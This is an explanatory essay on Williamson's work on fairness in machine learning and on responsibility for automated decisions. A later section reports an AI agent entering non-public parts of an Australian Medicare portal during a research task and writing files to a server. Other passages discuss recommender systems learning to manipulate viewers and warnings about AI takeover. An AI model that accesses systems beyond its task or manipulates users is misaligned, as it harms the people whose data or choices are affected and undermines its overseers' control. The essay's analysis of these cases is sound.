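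Dentcheva and Tian tested their method on the Adult dataset with three racial groups, measuring the share of actual high earners that each predictor found in each group. With a plain linear method, the rate for the lowest group was on average 74% of the rate for the highest. With their method it was 88%, and F1, a common measure of accuracy, rose slightly from 0.781 to 0.789. With men and women as the groups, their method was about as fair as an older one. They also trained predictors of public health insurance coverage on people in California and tested them in eight states. With five racial groups, their method had the best ratio in every state, but F1 fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas (from 0.675 to 0.639 in Texas). Risk measures therefore seem to work with more than two groups, but a fairer model can lose more accuracy in some states than in others.

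### Fairness as a kind of randomness

Many other definitions of fairness use statistical independence, which roughly means that knowing someone's group doesn't help you predict the decision. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) use the theory of Richard von Mises to explain what independence means for actual data. Von Mises, an early twentieth-century mathematician, defined probabilities as frequencies in endless sequences.

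A selection rule picks out some of the positions in a sequence of 0s and 1s. If the share of 1s in the whole sequence approaches a number p, the sequence is random relative to that rule when the share of 1s among the selected positions also approaches p. Von Mises had gamblers in mind. If coin tosses are random relative to the rule "bet on every third toss", betting only on those tosses gives no advantage.

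Suppose a bank accepts 300 of 1,000 applicants, or 30%. If it accepts 180 of the 600 in one group and 120 of the 400 in the other, the rate is 30% in both. Selecting by group leaves the rate unchanged, so acceptance is random relative to group. If it instead accepts 210 of the 600 and 90 of the 400, the rates are 35% and 22.5%, and acceptance is not random in this sense.

Derr and Williamson define fairness to a set of groups by this condition, so a sequence is, by definition, fair to the groups if and only if it is random relative to them. No sequence that contains both 0s and 1s can be random relative to every selection. In the example, one possible selection is the 300 people the bank accepted, whose acceptance rate is 100%. Someone therefore has to choose which selections matter, and Derr and Williamson conclude that calling data random is partly an ethical choice. They also conclude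 that data can't be "perfectly fair" to every possible group unless everyone gets the same result.

Their slogan, "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness", is stronger than this. The introduction calls the equivalence a hypothesis, and they concede that it holds only because machine learning defines fairness so narrowly. It covers three criteria:

- Independence compares acceptance rates, as above.
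- Separation compares them among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay.
- Sufficiency compares true outcomes among people who got the same decision.

Equal overall acceptance rates can conflict with equal acceptance rates among people who would repay. Suppose 360 people in the larger group and 160 in the smaller would repay, and the bank accepts 180 and 120 of them, respectively, and no one else. The overall rates are equal, but the bank accepts half of the good borrowers in the larger group and three quarters of those in the smaller.

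The link with randomness doesn't extend to CVaR. If the losses in the earlier table are error rates, model C is wrong for 40% of people in every group, so its errors are random relative to group and it counts as fair, while model A does not. Someone who used this criterion alone would mistakenly pick C, as would someone who used a penalty on gaps.

Real data are also finite, so exact equality is rare. If the bank drew its 300 by lottery, the two acceptance rates would typically differ by about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 12.5 points would be much more surprising than one of 2.5. Somebody therefore has to choose how large a gap to tolerate as well as which groups to compare, and Derr and Williamson leave the choice of tolerance for future work.

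### From groups to individuals

The bank could reach 180 and 120 by picking the most reliable applicants from the larger group and drawing lots in the smaller one. The rates would be equal, but a reliable applicant in the smaller group would have good reason to complain. Dentcheva and Tian recount an objection of this kind by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed in 2012 to treat similar individuals similarly. Their proposal requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task, and choosing that measure is another choice about values.

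Williamson and Menon's method allows each person to be treated as a group of one. This might be used to avoid the problem, but CVaR would then average the largest individual losses, which depend partly on luck. If ten people are each given a 10% chance of default and one of them defaults, the forecast was right for the ten together, but the squared loss is 0.81 for the person who defaulted and 0.01 for each of the others. Focusing on the largest losses would therefore mean focusing on people whose outcomes were unlikely, whether or not the model treated them badly.

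An individual's forecast also depends on which group the person is placed in. Suppose that 8% of borrowers aged 30 default, along with 4% of nurses and 15% of self-employed people. A self-employed nurse aged 30 belongs to all three groups, but none of these figures is that applicant's own risk. A narrower group may contain only a few people, like the three high earners in Höltgen and Williamson's example. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century. A machine learning model doesn't avoid it, because its designers still choose which features to record, and that choice determines which people the model can tell apart.

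Insurers have long argued about fairness. In *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) compare ideas of fairness in insurance and machine learning to question whether calibration makes predictions fair. Predictions are calibrated when the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of people given a 10% chance of default should default. A similar idea in insurance is "actuarial fairness", under which people pay premiums that match their expected claims.

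Suppose 200 young drivers claim €700 a year on average, and 800 older ones claim €200. An insurer can charge each driver the average for their age group, or charge everyone €300. Either way it takes in and pays out €300,000. Both schemes are calibrated, meaning that each premium equals the average claim among the people who pay it, but a careful 20-year-old pays €700 under one and €300 under the other. Choosing between them requires deciding how far people should share each other's risks, and whether it's fair to charge them for something they can't change, such as their age.

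Calibration can also serve different purposes. Derr, Jessie Finocchiaro and Williamson distinguish two in *Three Types of Calibration* (2025). One is that forecasts should match the average outcome among the cases that received them. The other is that people who act on forecasts should be able to estimate their losses correctly. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two coincide under certain conditions.

Neither purpose requires a forecast to distinguish between individuals. The predictor that gave all five borrowers a 40% chance of default was perfectly calibrated on them, since two of the five defaulted. A bank that relied on it would have expected the right number of defaults but would have treated A and E as equally risky.

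## Who is responsible for what a machine learning system does

In *AI as Mediator*, Williamson argues that the algorithm is not to blame when a bank relies on a poor forecast and refuses a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. He was replying to people who say that nobody should use AI for consequential decisions about people, often because they consider algorithms "biased". He thinks bias is impossible to define, since "one person's bias, is another's fine judgement". He would rather ask what it means to make a decision, and when somebody makes it.

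### The argument from delegation

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What a machine "decides" is the end of a chain that includes people as well as software.
2. Anyone who follows the chain back far enough will find a person, or several, who commissioned it.
3. Those people chose to delegate a decision to the machine.
4. Someone who delegates a decision stays responsible for the result.
5. So the blame lies ultimately with whoever commissioned the chain.

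Williamson defends the view in *The AI of ethics* that AI is an extension of human reasoning, and this view supports the third step. If a model extends its user's thinking, as a calculator does, the user can rely on it without surrendering their autonomy.

The second premise is hard to deny, because someone has to order the software. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. When people delegate to other people, the delegate usually shares the responsibility. A homeowner who hires a careless builder may be partly to blame when a wall collapses, but so is the builder. In this argument the machine is more like the builder's hammer, which can't be blamed. Williamson leaves some room for faults in the technology. He says it is absurd to blame the technological chains "(alone)", and he accepts that engineers can and should improve them.

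### The umbrella rule

Williamson's example is a man who is tired of getting drenched and resolves to take an umbrella whenever weather.com gives a chance of rain above 30%. Each morning he checks his phone and follows the rule. In Williamson's view, the man made the decision when he adopted the rule, and he can't blame the phone if he leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked.

The post gives no reason for choosing 30%, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose carrying the umbrella costs c, getting soaked costs s, and the umbrella keeps him completely dry. If the chance of rain is p, leaving it at home costs ps on average, while taking it costs c whatever the weather. He should take it when

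ps > c, or p > c/s

A 30% cut-off is best if carrying an umbrella is 30% as bad as getting soaked, say 3 units of inconvenience against 10. When the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella at home brings 2 units on average and taking it brings 3, so it is better to leave it. When the chance is 40%, leaving it brings 4 on average, so it is better to take it. Someone with a laptop in a cloth bag, for whom a soaking would be 60 units bad, should use a cut-off of 5%. The threshold therefore expresses a value judgement about how much a person minds carrying an umbrella compared with getting wet, and anyone who knows the rule can dispute that judgement.

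The best cut-off also depends on facts. If the umbrella prevents only 80% of the harm, it rises to 37.5%. The forecasts must also be calibrated. Williamson slightly misdescribes the risk when he says he chose to get rained on 3 times out of 10, because 30% is the highest risk the rule allows. For example, if the forecasts on four mornings without the umbrella are 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, the average risk is 15%.

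### Why an explicit rule might help

Williamson thinks such a rule has a "very great advantage" over deciding by feel each morning, because people can judge how well it works. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that over 100 mornings the forecast is above 30% on 40 mornings, and it rains on 24 of those. It also rains on 6 of the other 60. If carrying the umbrella costs 3 and getting wet costs 10, following the rule costs 40 × 3 + 6 × 10 = 180. Always carrying the umbrella costs 300, as does never carrying it. The man could try a cut-off of 20% on the same records and see whether the total falls.

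He believes this also holds for more serious decisions. To hand a decision to a machine, people have to make their reasoning precise enough to put into mathematics, and then they can test it and perhaps improve it. He compares AI with writing and mathematics, which he also counts as technologies and thinks have helped people behave better. As he puts it, "there is no moral philosophy without language". He therefore inverts "the ethics of AI" into "the AI of ethics", meaning that solving many ethical problems will depend on making better use of tools for thinking, such as AI. In *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, a review of the book, Politi (2022) reads the chapter as being about how AI may influence "or even guide" moral reasoning.

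Williamson goes a little too far when he says that there is "really nothing to evaluate" if he decides by intuition each morning. He could record his choices and count how often he got soaked. But an explicit rule lets him work out what he would have done on other days, and change one part of the rule at a time.

A bigger difficulty is that the man with the umbrella suffers from both kinds of mistake himself, while a bank doesn't suffer the harm to a reliable borrower it refuses. Its rule could be explicit and well tested and still leave that harm out. Writing the rule down helps the borrower only if people outside the bank can see and challenge it. Much of a learned model also isn't explicit in the way that "30%" is. The bank can state its loss function and cut-off but may be unable to explain in words why the model gave this borrower a high chance of default.

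Five months before Williamson's post, the same website published "Responsibility Cannot Be Delegated to an Algorithm", an interview with Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer science professor in Tübingen. According to Machine Learning for Science's *Science Stories*, she is convinced that people, not machines, should resolve certain questions. Williamson could accept the title, but they might still disagree about what it takes for a person to resolve a question. On his account, someone who sets the threshold has already resolved it, and the machine only applies the answer. That seems fine for deciding when to carry an umbrella, but a judge might accept a general rule about bail and still want to hear from a defendant whose circumstances nobody considered when writing it.

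### Whether the people who build the model share the blame

The people who commission a model often don't choose its loss function. Suppose a bank asks a contractor for a model that will reduce bad loans. An engineer then chooses the squared loss and decides whether to average it or use CVaR with some value of α. These choices can affect who gets a loan, and the bank's managers may not know about them.

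In the 2021 post, Williamson puts responsibility "ultimately" with the commissioner and doesn't say whether practitioners share it. He comes closest to addressing this when he criticises corporations run by people who "deliberately designed these systems for the sole purpose of manipulation".

Williamson went further in a 2024 talk, telling his audience that "when you delegate, you are still responsible". The statement is broad enough to cover an engineer who hands a chosen objective to an optimisation program. He told people who build models to show their working and pass it on, and asked who would enter a skyscraper without tests of every pour of its concrete. He also suggested that the problems of AI-powered bureaucracy could be blamed entirely on the objective function, but he didn't say who should answer for choosing it.

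The claim that practitioners share responsibility for the results is an inference from Williamson's view that choosing a loss or a risk measure is a value choice. The inference also depends on the premise that people who make value choices on behalf of others share responsibility for what follows.

The further premise seems right, at least when the engineer could have known what difference the choice would make. An engineer who shows the bank the effects of three values of α and asks it to pick one has left much of the decision to the bank. If the engineer picks one without telling anybody, the bank has hardly made that choice. Blaming the engineer needn't excuse the bank, since two parties can both be fully responsible for the same harm.

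In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say more directly that designers remain responsible for safety even as their systems become more capable and less predictable. *Technology and Australia's Future* (Williamson, Nic Raghnaill and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) of which Williamson was lead author, noted that fully autonomous cars might shift liability to manufacturers. This concerns who pays after an accident, but it suggests that responsibility can extend beyond whoever put the machine to use.

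### Manipulation as a service

Williamson's main target is the online advertising business. He writes that a company like Google or Facebook can have excellent data security and still use people's data, with their consent, to manipulate them without their knowing it. He calls this business model "manipulation as a service". He thinks the companies have persuaded people to think of privacy as keeping information secret, when the significant harms come from what the companies do with it.

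He sees the same "bait-and-switch" when large advertising companies sponsor research on bias and fairness. If everyone is looking for flaws in the technology, the people who profit from it can "hide in plain sight". His complaint is about which questions get attention, so it could be true even if all the sponsored research is good. But Williamson offers no evidence about what the companies fund or how that funding affects the field. One could test the charge by comparing the topics of company-funded papers with those of similar papers that had other funding.

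His case against the business model assumes that advertising is effective only if it manipulates people. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems using four criteria, which can be used to check this assumption. The table applies them to two invented advertisements. The first is a plumber's ad, labelled as an ad and shown when someone searches for help with a burst pipe. The second is a gambling ad aimed at someone who is trying to quit, by a system that has learned when they are likely to give in.

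| Criterion | Question | Plumber's ad | Gambling ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people improve the system's results in training? | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Can we understand the system as planning how its influence will serve its objective? | Probably not | Probably |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour? | Mostly not | Yes |
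| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been without it? | No | Yes |

The plumber's ad works if the customer calls, and it clearly meets only the first criterion. The premise is therefore false as Williamson states it. Carroll and colleagues don't require all four criteria for something to count as manipulation, and they point out that there is no agreed definition. But a definition that included the plumber's ad would cover nearly all attempts to influence anyone. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging. Williamson needs a similar distinction because he wants machine learning to persuade people with better arguments.

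A weaker premise would be enough for most of his purposes. A company that earns money by changing people's behaviour has an incentive to manipulate them whenever that pays better than informing them. It's harder to say how often companies do manipulate people. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) distinguish two kinds of targeting. One matches people with products or content they may like, and the other tailors the message to the kind of persuasion that works on them. Experiments suggest that the second can work, but Benn and Lazar found little public information about how widely companies use it.

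Benn and Lazar also think that critics concentrate too much on what companies do to individual users. They think the deeper problem is legitimacy, because companies have gained great power over what people see and do online without society ever properly deciding whether they should have it. If a platform stopped every manipulative ad, its managers would still choose what hundreds of millions of people read, and most of those people would have no say in it. Tracing each harm to a responsible person, as Williamson recommends, wouldn't change that. Benn and Lazar argue that people have to decide collectively how to distribute this power.

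### An agent that entered a Medicare portal

Williamson assumes that the people behind manipulative systems designed them to manipulate, but they may not have. Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender system trained to increase viewing time might learn to draw people into a long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it are reluctant to stop. No engineer needs to have thought of this. The strongest objection to the delegation argument is therefore that many people contribute to a chain, and the system at the end of it can do things that none of them ordered.

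In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that it had reached patient records.

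The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government agency Services Australia on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The government made the breach public two weeks after the notice, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

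Williamson's argument applies well to part of this. People at OpenAI built the agent, let it use the internet and, once they knew about the breach, decided when to tell Australia. Saying that the agent did it would be a poor excuse for any of them.

The entry itself is harder to fit. The man with the umbrella knows that his rule can lead to only two actions, taking the umbrella or leaving it. Someone who asks an agent to research healthcare costs can't list everything it might do, and there is no sign in these accounts that anyone asked for non-public files. The commissioner could be whoever set the task, the managers who approved the agent, or the company as a whole. The engineers who trained the agent and designed its restrictions also contributed.

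Philosophers call this kind of case a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm but no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. Williamson could reply that OpenAI knowingly ran a risk, much as the man does when he leaves his umbrella at home. That seems fair if the company could have foreseen that an agent might enter places it shouldn't, even without foreseeing this portal. But then the company is at fault for taking too few precautions, and showing that requires finding out what it knew and could have done, as well as placing it at the start of the chain. A law could instead make the company pay for any damage its agents cause, whether or not it was careless, though this would leave open who was at fault.

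### Self-directed machines and regulation

In 2021, Williamson wrote that people needn't worry about "some self-directed technology" gaining autonomy. He was concerned that people were losing their own autonomy to corporations. Some prominent AI researchers strongly disagree about the technology. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has long warned of a real risk that AI systems will take control away from people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned publicly since 2023 that AI may become more intelligent than people and escape their control.

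These warnings are forecasts and could be wrong. Still, Williamson's ranking of the dangers looks dated. He wrote before AI agents were in wide use, and the Medicare breach is a small example of a system going beyond what people asked of it.

The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on that ranking. A company could be entirely responsible for a system that it can no longer stop. But courts and governments usually hold people to account after the harm, and they can do so only while they still have the power, so accountability would come too late for a takeover.

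Williamson doesn't appear to have published anything on AI takeover or on whether to pause AI development, but he has written about regulating technology in general. In the 2015 report, he and his colleagues advised governments to regulate the effects of using a technology instead of the technology itself. If a drone photographs someone's garden, for example, they would treat that as a breach of privacy, not a problem with drones. They also cited an American scheme that limited sulphur dioxide emissions but let companies trade allowances and choose how to cut their emissions. The government had expected cleaning up a ton to cost $750 and power companies had said up to $1,500, but allowances traded at about $150. When the report came out, Williamson called it vital not to underestimate the pace of technological change, according to ACOLA's *Adoption of new technologies crucial to Australia’s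 future* (2015).

A footnote in the report makes an exception for technologies that "can cause great harm" in the wrong hands, such as nuclear technology, genetic engineering and autonomous weapons. Regulating these technologies directly seems justified. If Christiano and Hinton are right, advanced AI would probably belong on that list too, although it could then do great harm in anyone's hands. Williamson and colleagues didn't list it in 2015, and Williamson doesn't seem to have said whether he would now.
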